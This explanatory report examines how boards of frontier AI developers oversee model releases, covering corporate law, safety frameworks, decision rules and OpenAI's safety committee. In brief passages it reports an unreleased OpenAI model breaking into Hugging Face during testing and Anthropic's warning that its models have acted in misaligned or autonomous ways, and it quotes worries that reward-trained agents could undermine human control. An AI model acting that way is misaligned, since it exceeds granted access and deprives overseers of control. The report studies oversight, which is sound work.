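# Board Oversight of Frontier AI Releases and the Role of Employee Directors

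## What boards do and what a release decision is

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. A handful of companies build them. OpenAI makes the models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini and xAI makes Grok, while Meta and Microsoft train their own models. Each company decides when a new model is ready, who may use it, and under what conditions. This release decision covers use inside the company as well as sale to the public.

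An AI company's board of directors is a small group with the legal power to overrule the people who build and sell its models. Board oversight of releases is how the board makes release decisions, reviews them or stays out of them. Some directors also work for the company. Most of these are senior executives, but in some countries the workforce elects directors too. This raises the question of whether the people who build and test a model should have a vote on the board that can withhold it from release.

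### Shareholders, directors and management

This section uses Delaware law as its base case. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, including Anthropic, according to the cover page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Every state has its own equivalent of Delaware's central provision, as Open Casebook notes.

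Section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* gives directors responsibility for the company's business, which they either manage themselves or direct others to manage. In a large company, the directors appoint a chief executive and other officers, who make up management, and leave nearly every decision to them. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few large matters such as a merger, but they do not run the company. A shareholder who thinks a model is too dangerous to release cannot order the company to hold it back, even with most of the votes. A majority can remove directors, usually without giving a reason, and elect others. Where one class of shares elects certain directors, only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause.

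The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the company's directors. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the trust could fire the chief executive only indirectly, by electing directors who were willing to do it.

Corporate law has no special rule for AI models, so the board has authority over their release, as it does over the rest of the business, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Management can make release decisions only to the extent that the board has delegated them. A board that has never discussed a release has delegated the decision by silence, and can take it back with a vote.

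The law allows a board to act quickly. Under Section 141, directors can give a committee, even a committee of one, almost all of the board's authority over the business. The main exceptions are bylaw changes and matters that need a shareholder vote. A board can therefore give a safety committee the power to stop a release. Directors can also meet by telephone, or act without meeting if every member consents in writing, so a single director who declines to sign can force a proper discussion.

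### What directors owe, and what protects them

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit. Directors owe theirs to the company and its shareholders, and it has two parts, care and loyalty. *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide to its corporate law, describes the duty of care as a duty to make informed decisions. Directors must consider the information that matters to a decision, and they should read what management gives them critically. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and to keep their personal interests out of their decisions. It also forbids breaking the law for profit. Directors must make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for obeying the laws that apply to it, and that senior managers follow those policies. If a statute requires a developer to test its models before release, the board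 cannot choose to skip the tests and pay the fine.

These duties come with a protection called the business judgment rule. Courts presume that a decision was proper, and will not second-guess it even if it turns out badly, as long as most of the directors had no conflicting interest and the board acted with due care and in good faith.

Suppose a board learns from test results that a new model can help an amateur break into company networks. The directors question the safety team for two hours, hear management's plan for extra safeguards, and vote to release it. The model then does great damage. A court applying the business judgment rule would look at how the directors informed themselves and whether they had a stake in the decision, not at whether the release was wise. The rule would protect a board on the same terms if it held a profitable model back for six months and lost its customers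 to a rival. Because this protection depends on how directors decide, they have a selfish reason to want good briefing papers and a record of having read them.

The law gives directors only a modest incentive to inform themselves. Delaware courts generally find a breach of the duty of care only where directors were grossly negligent, and a company's charter may exempt directors from paying damages for such a breach. Section 141 of the Delaware General Corporation Law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. A board that heard about a model only from the executives who wanted to release it could well avoid liability. Getting directors to seek independent evidence will therefore require something other than the threat of a lawsuit.

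### What a public benefit corporation changes

Directors of an ordinary company must pursue the interests of its shareholders. Yosifon (2026) calls this settled law and stresses that directors have discretion only over how to pursue that goal. In practice, that discretion is wide. A board can delay a model because a disaster would bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, and a court is unlikely to object. But the board would have trouble defending a delay made purely for the benefit of others if it admitted that the delay would cost shareholders money in both the short and long term.

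A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that names a specific public benefit in its charter. Under the public benefit provisions of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, its directors must balance that benefit with the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic's public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The company warns investors that it may delay or give up opportunities for that purpose, even if this lowers the value of their shares in the near term.

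The balancing duty is easy to satisfy. A director meets it if the decision is informed and disinterested and is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock does not by itself make a director of a public benefit corporation interested. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares, including some options, for Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, worth roughly $20 billion at the price of the November 2026 share sale. Under the statute, he can still count as disinterested when he weighs profit against public safety.

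The public cannot enforce the balance either. Directors owe outsiders no duty on account of the public benefit, so a person harmed by a model has no claim under these provisions. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. Buying 2% of Anthropic's outstanding shares would have cost about $22 billion at the offer price, based on the figures in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Now that the company is listed, about 24,100 shares are enough. Listing made it far easier for shareholders to sue Anthropic's directors over the balance, but no easier to win.

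Courts have rarely ruled on public benefit corporations. The first Delaware ruling on their directors' duties came on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing*, a dispute over a financing that could raise two investors' stake in a private company from about 25% to nearly 85%. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claims and held that directors who sell control of a public benefit corporation do not have to seek only the best price. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that an informed and disinterested board with a rational purpose should have significant protection. They are partners at Wilson Sonsini, which is named on the cover of Anthropic's S-1, but another law firm, Wachtell Lipton (2026), reads the central holding the same way. The *Drakes Landing* plaintiffs complained mainly about money.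 It is still uncertain how a court would treat a shareholder who argued that a board had given safety too little weight, though the wording of the statute favours the board.

Ordinary corporate law applies wherever the public benefit provisions do not add to it, so the board still directs the company and shareholders elect the board. The directors must report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but they need not publish the report unless the charter or bylaws require it. The public benefit form allows a board to be cautious but does little to constrain an incautious one, because it does not require a safety committee, a test before release or a board seat for employees.

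### The decisions inside a release

A release is a series of decisions within the company, sometimes made months apart and possibly by different people, though outsiders see it as an announcement on a particular day.

The earliest decision is whether to continue training. Developers train a model over weeks or months and can test it along the way. After each round of tests, somebody decides whether to continue, stop or change course. If the model has picked up a dangerous skill, such as finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software, it poses some risk even before launch, because a thief could copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and use the model.

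Internal deployment comes next, when the developer's own staff or systems use a model before or without any outside release. Engineers may have it write code, run experiments, or work as an agent, a program that acts on its own on the company's computers for hours at a time. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. If that reading is right, the most consequential use of a new model may come before any customer can buy it.

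Under limited access, a company gives the model only to chosen customers or outside testers. It may stop there temporarily or permanently. In their prospectus letter to investors, Anthropic's founders say they initially held one model back from wide release because its cyber capabilities had advanced too far (highlighted in Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic goes public*).

General release opens the model to anyone who signs up or, if the company publishes the weights, to anyone with the hardware to run it. It can also happen in stages. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes between February and November 2019. It made a separate decision for each size and watched for misuse before releasing the larger ones.

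A company may later remove safeguards for some users. For example, a public model might refuse all requests to attack a computer system, but a bank's security team has good reason to want a version that complies. The model is the same one the board approved, but the danger now depends on how well the company checks who is asking. Because the request comes in through customer service, the board can easily miss it.

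The last decision is whether to withdraw a model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, although this disrupts customers who have built on it. It cannot recall weights it has published. How a company releases a model therefore determines whether its board can withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

A board that reviews only the public launch first sees the model near the end of this sequence. Theft, misuse by insiders and harmful behavior by the model itself can all happen earlier. According to Vonk, the first risk in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have behaved in unintended, misaligned or autonomous ways before and may do so again. An agent with access to company systems can do that at any time during internal deployment. Late review also adds financial pressure, because directors who first hear of a problem in launch week have to weigh it against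 bills that the launch was supposed to help pay. The Tech Portal reports that by the time of its listing, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months.

A board can begin its review before launch by deciding in advance which test results or kinds of access require management to stop and come back to it, and leaving the rest to staff. Outside directors work part-time and cannot approve every training run or new internal use, and a board that tried would soon be signing papers it had not read. Whether a company's board has set such conditions is a better guide to its oversight than whether it voted on the latest product.

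### Employee directors and observers

An employee director is a voting director who also works for the company, usually as an executive director, who is part of management. Anthropic's seven-member board has two executive directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. When executive directors vote on a release, they are often reviewing a proposal from their own subordinates.

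A worker-elected director is one whom the company's employees elect. German law gives employees of large companies the right to elect such directors, a form of codetermination. At the carmaker Volkswagen, employee representatives hold ten of the twenty seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Employee shareholding is different from this right. Anthropic's staff, for example, can hold special Class E shares that let them vote on a few narrow matters but not elect directors.

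Both kinds of employee director owe the company the same fiduciary duty as the other directors. A worker-elected director is no more bound to vote as the staff wish than an investor's nominee is to follow the investor's orders.

A board observer may attend meetings and read the board's papers but has no vote. An observer can learn of a release early and argue against it. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest outside investor, held an observer seat on OpenAI's board from late 2023 until it gave the seat up in July 2024.

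### Six companies compared

SpaceX, which owned xAI by June 2026 according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), sold shares to the public that month, and Anthropic followed on November 19. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports that OpenAI does not plan to do so before 2027. The table's information on votes at SpaceX comes from The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, and the name of Anthropic's committee comes from The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. An entry with a year in brackets describes the position in that year, which may have changed by December 2026. "None known" is a weaker claim than "none", since a company can set up a committee without announcing it.

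| Company | Legal form | Board safety committee | Worker-elected director | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation (2025) | Safety and Security Committee (2025) | None (2025) | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors (2025) |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, listed | Safety and risk committee | None | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the founders hold 50.1% of general votes |
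| Google | Subsidiary of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company (2025) | None specific to AI safety (2025) | None (2025) | Co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin (2025) |
| Meta | Ordinary listed company (2025) | None specific to AI safety (2025) | None (2025) | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive (2025) |
| xAI | Owned by SpaceX, a listed company | None known | None known | Elon Musk, through SpaceX |
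| Microsoft | Ordinary listed company (2025) | None specific to AI safety; a public policy committee covers responsible AI (2025) | None (2025) | No controlling shareholder (2025) |

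## Who has the power to stop a release

A board has the legal power to stop any release, but the company still has to set rules for who decides first, when the directors hear about it, and what happens if they do nothing. Most developers publish part of these rules in a safety framework, their policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards each one requires.

### Five decision rules

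The possible rules run from weak to strong.

| Rule | Who must act to stop a release | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Notice: management tells the board afterwards | Management; the board can only order a withdrawal | The model goes out |
| Consultation: management hears the board, then decides | Management | The model goes out |
| Reversal: management decides and the board may overturn it | A majority of the board | The model goes out |
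| Committee hold: a safety committee may delay the release | A majority of the committee | The model goes out |
| Prior approval: no release without the board's vote | Nobody; the board must act to release | The model stays in |

If a four-member safety committee splits evenly over a model with worrying test results, the release goes ahead when a majority is needed to stop it, but not when a majority is needed to approve it. Designers of such a check should decide what happens in a tie before they argue over who sits on the committee.

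Requiring only that the board be notified is the fastest rule. It leaves the decision with people who understand the tests and makes clear which executive is responsible. But directors who learn of a danger after launch can only try to reverse the release, which is impossible once a model's weights are published. The executive who decides is usually also responsible for revenue.

Consultation lets directors ask questions while the answers can still change the plan. It probably gives them more influence than a formal right to be consulted suggests, since chief executives will not lightly ignore a board that can dismiss them. But it also blurs responsibility, because directors whose advice management hears and ignores still take some of the blame for a decision they had no vote on.

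A power to reverse release decisions gives the board the last word and leaves the daily work to management. But the directors have to learn of a decision before launch, and most of them must be willing to overrule the chief executive in front of his own staff. That is close to a vote of no confidence, so a board would probably do it only in the most serious cases. Without a fixed waiting period between decision and launch, the board may be told of a release but have no time to reverse it. A waiting period would delay the launch by a few days and give the board time to act.

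A board committee needs fewer people to hold a release than the full board does. It can meet at short notice, build up some expertise and delay a launch without a full board revolt. But it is also easier to fill with directors friendly to management, and the full board can take back the committee's powers unless something outside the board protects them.

Prior approval is the only rule that makes management bring the evidence to the directors, because management cannot release a model without their consent. It also delays releases, and a divided board could block a harmless update. Since part-time directors cannot study every new version, the rule makes most sense for rare decisions, such as the first model to reach a new level of danger, with a lighter rule for the rest.

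### OpenAI: from reversal to a committee hold

Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, management made the decisions and the board could overturn them. The framework also limited the development or deployment of models based on their risk level and set up an internal Safety Advisory Group, according to the summary under *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies.

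The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, kept that order. A covered model first goes through automated tests for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, and the advisory group judges whether the model has reached the "High" threshold, meaning it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, or the "Critical" threshold, meaning it could open a new one. If it has reached either, staff write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and the risk that would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or ask for stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

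The advisory group cannot block anything. Management appoints its members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who has the final say within the group. Management can also decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may review decisions and demand information, and the full board may reverse a decision or order a different course. The decision clauses do not require a waiting period before launch.

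The committee's position changed in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring as a public benefit corporation. Under the terms reported by Delaware News (2025), the state's news service, the SSC stayed a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company. It can require safeguards, including a halt to a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This moved OpenAI from reversal to a committee hold. It also means the committee could still stop a release if management raised a threshold.

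The terms also require the for-profit company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to balance the two. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, ranks this duty as the most important of the twenty concessions the attorneys general secured. The hold may matter more for releases, because the duty has no effect on decisions that never reach the directors.

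OpenAI cannot rewrite these concessions alone, because they rest on a statement from Delaware's attorney general and on the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which both sides signed. The committee's power to halt still has two gaps: a release goes ahead unless the committee stops it, and the Delaware terms spell out the power only for releases, although the committee also oversees development. The committee could presumably demand safeguards for a model used inside the company, but it is less clear whether it could order staff to stop using one.

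The older rules have worked least well for internal use. The Preparedness Framework covers some internal use, including significant agents that represent a substantial increase in capability, and it requires safeguards during development for Critical models. Yet during testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which a rule about launches could not have prevented. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates to 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

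OpenAI's rewrite of the framework came later than the company had planned. In the existing text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), it was still applying that framework when it designated its newest model, Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model needed a safety review to advance to each new stage, including internal deployment. The board committee oversees those determinations, which gives it a view of more decisions,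 but overseeing is a weaker role than approving, and the default stays the same.

### Anthropic: notice, with one exception

Anthropic uses the weakest rule for most decisions and the strongest for one. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, centres on a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment plans go ahead. They then promptly send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two officers.

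The exception concerns marginal risk, the argument that a company's models add relatively little danger given what other developers' models already make possible. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. The exception is well chosen, because a company under commercial pressure will find the argument easy to believe, and every developer can make it about all the others at the same time. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It does not need its board's approval to do so, but it must first confirm that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

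Anthropic's exception has a weak trigger, though. It requires board approval only if marginal risk played a "major role", and the policy leaves judgment calls on interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who would otherwise decide without the board. The approval also applies to periodic Risk Reports rather than to individual launches. If Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. The approval clause as worded does not cover that analysis, so a board that wanted to vote before the launch would have to ask.

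The policy partly covers internal deployment. Risk Reports include an internal model if it could pose risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or from automated research, and if those risks significantly exceed the ones in an earlier report. Any model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model has reached a new level of risk. The next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to deploy the model and whether the decision still looks reasonable. The model may be in use throughout this process, so the review can come after the risk has begun.

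Since April 2026, the Trust has had the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers. These powers give the trustees better information, but do not let them delay anything unless the marginal-risk exception applies.

### The promise to pause and the power to amend

When Anthropic's policy began in September 2023, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. By May 2025, the commitment was more flexible. Under that month's edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, the company would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

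Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated February 24, 2026, dropped the general promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't. It cites a collective action problem: if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This argument has some merit, but a promise that depends on competitors gives the least protection when competition is fiercest, which is also when a board is under the most pressure to approve a release.

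Two promises to delay remain, both for models that cross a high threshold. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI has automated the research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until it can match them. In other cases, the company may pause but has not promised to, as Anthropic (2026) clarified in April.

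This changes the job of a director who wants to hold management to its policy. Under the 2023 version, the director could ask whether the safeguards for this level of capability were in place, and if they weren't, the policy required the company to stop. Now the director has to ask how far ahead the company is and how good its rivals' safeguards are. Both questions call for judgment, and management knows more than the board about them and has an interest in the answers. The board has the same legal power to stop a release as it did in 2023, but directors can no longer point to a rule that management has already accepted.

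Management cannot rewrite Anthropic's policy alone. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The Trust cannot veto an amendment, though it elects most of the directors who vote on it. Directors have to keep up with frequent changes, as Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between late February and early July 2026. Many of the edits were clarifications, and some gave the Trust more power. The July version narrowed guaranteed access to the fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

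OpenAI's management has more freedom to change its safety policy than Anthropic's does. An advisory group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or his delegate decides. The board can reverse the decision if it notices it, but it is still enforcing a policy that the people it oversees can edit. A board can address this by insisting on voting on amendments, as Anthropic's board does, or by holding a power to stop releases that does not depend on the policy, as OpenAI's SSC now does. Combining the two would be the strongest arrangement, but neither company has published one that does so.

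### The other four developers

The 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft gave their boards a much smaller role. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, Google DeepMind, which builds Google's models, required internal governance bodies to find a safety case adequate before general release of a model that had reached a critical capability level. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind also required this review before large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

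Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, left approval to senior leaders. If a model reached the "high" risk level, Meta would not release it and would limit access to a core research team until safeguards reduced the risk. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from the same month, gave the final decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme or their delegates. xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, from August 2025, provided for "risk owners" to handle particular dangers but did not clearly identify who would approve a release.

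In the table, a year in brackets again marks a position that may since have changed.

| Developer | Who decides | Stated role of the board | Place on the scale | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | Committee may halt a release; board may reverse a decision | Committee hold | Partly covered; reviews at each stage by November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Receives decisions; must approve reports that lean on marginal risk | Notice, with prior approval in one case | Partly covered, mostly after the fact |
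| Google DeepMind (2025) | Internal governance bodies | None stated | None | Large-scale use of models that could speed up AI research |
| Meta (2025) | Senior leadership | None stated | None | Access limits for high-risk models |
| xAI (2025) | Not clearly identified | None stated | None | No separate rule known |
| Microsoft (2025) | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | General corporate oversight | None | No separate rule known |

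"None" on the scale means that management had made no public commitment even to tell the directors about a release decision. These boards keep their authority under corporate law, but a director who wanted to intervene would first have to find out about the decision.

### How the frameworks score

The most detailed comparison of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, the quotations behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

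Scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best company on each criterion would have scored 54%.

Risk governance, one of the four parts of the assessment, covers decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board-level oversight, risk culture and transparency. The median score was 20%, but the best practices in the group would together score 75%, the widest such gap in the assessment. Stelling and colleagues suggest the gap exists because companies can borrow governance from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. If that is right, weak board oversight is the easiest weakness to fix, because a company can write down who can stop a release without solving a research problem.

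The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero. Anthropic received 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each received 25% for mentioning something similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like a pause, and they often did not say clearly who had the final decision or a veto.

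The scores measure companies' written policies rather than their conduct, so a company with an active board but a thin document would score badly. The scoring involves judgment, and three of the researchers, Malcolm Murray, Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, helped write the risk management framework that the study uses as its benchmark. The ratings predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the 34% score applies to a version no longer in force. For a board, the finding about vague language is more useful than the ranking, because if outsiders cannot tell from a framework who may stop a release, the company's directors may not know either.

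### What outside rules require of boards

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a board to approve a release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, including when they use their models internally. A company must describe its internal governance but can choose how to set it up, so a framework that gives the board no role can comply. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, builds on the same kind of framework.

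The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a developer can show that it meets them by signing a voluntary code of practice. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to assign responsibility for overseeing those risks, for example to a board committee. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

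A company can meet the oversight requirement without involving its main board. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for California and the EU, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in Europe, oversee these risks for EU purposes. They might be able to keep a model out of the European market, but they probably could not stop its training, its internal use or its launch in the United States. Material changes to the document also go to the SSC "for oversight", which does not amount to a vote.

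That document also shows how companies keep binding duties separate from promises. OpenAI designates it, not the Preparedness Framework, as its official framework under California law. The clause that allows the board to reverse a decision is in the Preparedness Framework, which the compliance document cites only as a source of more detail. Anthropic likewise describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate documents. California therefore probably could not fine either company for ignoring its own rule on who decides. Companies have a legitimate reason for the split, since a company that risks a fine for every sentence will promise less. But the clauses that matter most to a board are probably the hardest for a regulator to enforce as a result. OpenAI's concessions to the attorneys general are the exception, because the company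 made them to public officials.

The newest commitment is also a promise, with no legal force. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Google, Meta and xAI had no known board committee for AI safety, so the accord could bring frontier risk before a designated group of their directors for the first time. A company that let its committee lapse would face embarrassment but no penalty under the accord.

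## Who sits on the safety committee

The power to hold a release has little effect if the people who have it cannot understand the evidence or do not want to upset management. Most public information about how these people are chosen comes from OpenAI, which has changed the membership and legal position of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) several times since 2024.

### How OpenAI's committee took shape

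When OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on May 28, 2024, the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the four directors on the committee. The others were Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. OpenAI also appointed five senior employees: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security (OpenAI, 2024). The committee's first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined the committee in June.

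Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, had resigned earlier in May, accusing OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". Fortune (2024) suggested that this could draw scrutiny to Altman's place on the committee. Altman was helping to review his own management alongside five of his employees, and an employee who thought a model was unsafe would have had to tell the committee so in front of him.

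Later that summer, Zico Kolter joined the board and the committee. He directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and OpenAI said it appointed him for his expertise in AI safety and alignment.

After the 90-day review, the committee recommended that it be reconstituted. In September 2024 Kolter became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Altman, Taylor and the five employees left the committee. The Decoder reported that senior management would brief the new committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee could delay a release "along with the full board". It was unclear from that phrase whether the committee could act alone.

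### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 made it important which board its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belonged to. There are two boards, one for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and one for OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models and that the foundation controls. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The SSC is a committee of the foundation's board under the memorandum OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). The foundation's directors owe their duties to the foundation, its mission and the public, so a member who votes to hold a model back does not have to justify the vote to the company's shareholders.

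The memorandum confirms that the committee can require safeguards or halt a release. It also provides for a contract between the foundation and the operating company that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Read literally, this means the company needs approval before a release, rather than being free to proceed unless the committee halts it, so a tied vote would prevent the release. But OpenAI has not disclosed the wording of the contract or the September 2024 written consent that sets out the committee's mandate. Not For Private Gain points out that outsiders therefore cannot tell which decisions count as "safety and security" and need approval.

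In an interview for O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025), Kolter described the committee's power more modestly, as an ability to "request delays" until the company puts certain safeguards in place. He also said that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had. But the agreements did make that authority harder to remove quietly, because OpenAI must now give the California attorney general advance notice of any material change to it.

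The chair of the SSC must be a director of the foundation and may not be a director of the operating company. Kolter can instead attend every meeting of the operating company's board and its committees as an observer. He receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus any additional material they get on safety and security. This keeps him informed without making him responsible for the company's commercial success. But if management keeps a problem from the operating company's board, his observer rights do not entitle him to hear about it.

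In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain called the restructuring a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan but still considered it contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano became the committee's second AI safety researcher in September 2026. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests, and has evaluated frontier models for the US government. He has a vote on the foundation's board and on the SSC. He is only an observer on the operating company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

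Christiano is still a senior technical adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Without these recusals, he could be assessing a model for the government while overseeing its developer. They also mean that CAISI loses an experienced evaluator for that work. The announced recusals apply to his government job, so he can presumably still vote at OpenAI on a model that CAISI has tested.

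He also led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He is a former employee rather than an employee director, because no OpenAI manager now decides his pay or career. A former employee can be a good compromise between an insider and an outsider. He knows how the company's researchers think and which questions they find uncomfortable. But his inside knowledge is five years old, and it can be hard to overrule former colleagues. The foundation did not say in its announcement whether he still holds OpenAI equity from those years.

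Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He called these figures subjective beliefs, not model outputs. He does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. He said that his decision neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify. This warning is sensible because a company can gain credibility from a respected critic's name whether or not it listens to him.

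The dangers Christiano describes would arise mostly before a release. He worries that AI systems could soon automate AI research and improve very quickly, and that training agents to maximize reward could lead them to undermine human control. Both could happen inside the company while the public is still using an older model. To do much about them, he will need the SSC's power to halt releases as well as its authority over development, which is less clearly documented.

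### Independence and expertise

Keeping executives off a safety committee stops them from approving their own proposals. OpenAI did this in September 2024, but it also removed the five employees who probably knew the most about the models. They can still brief the committee, but no longer help decide what it asks or hear its private discussions. A committee without insiders therefore needs other ways to find out what the staff know.

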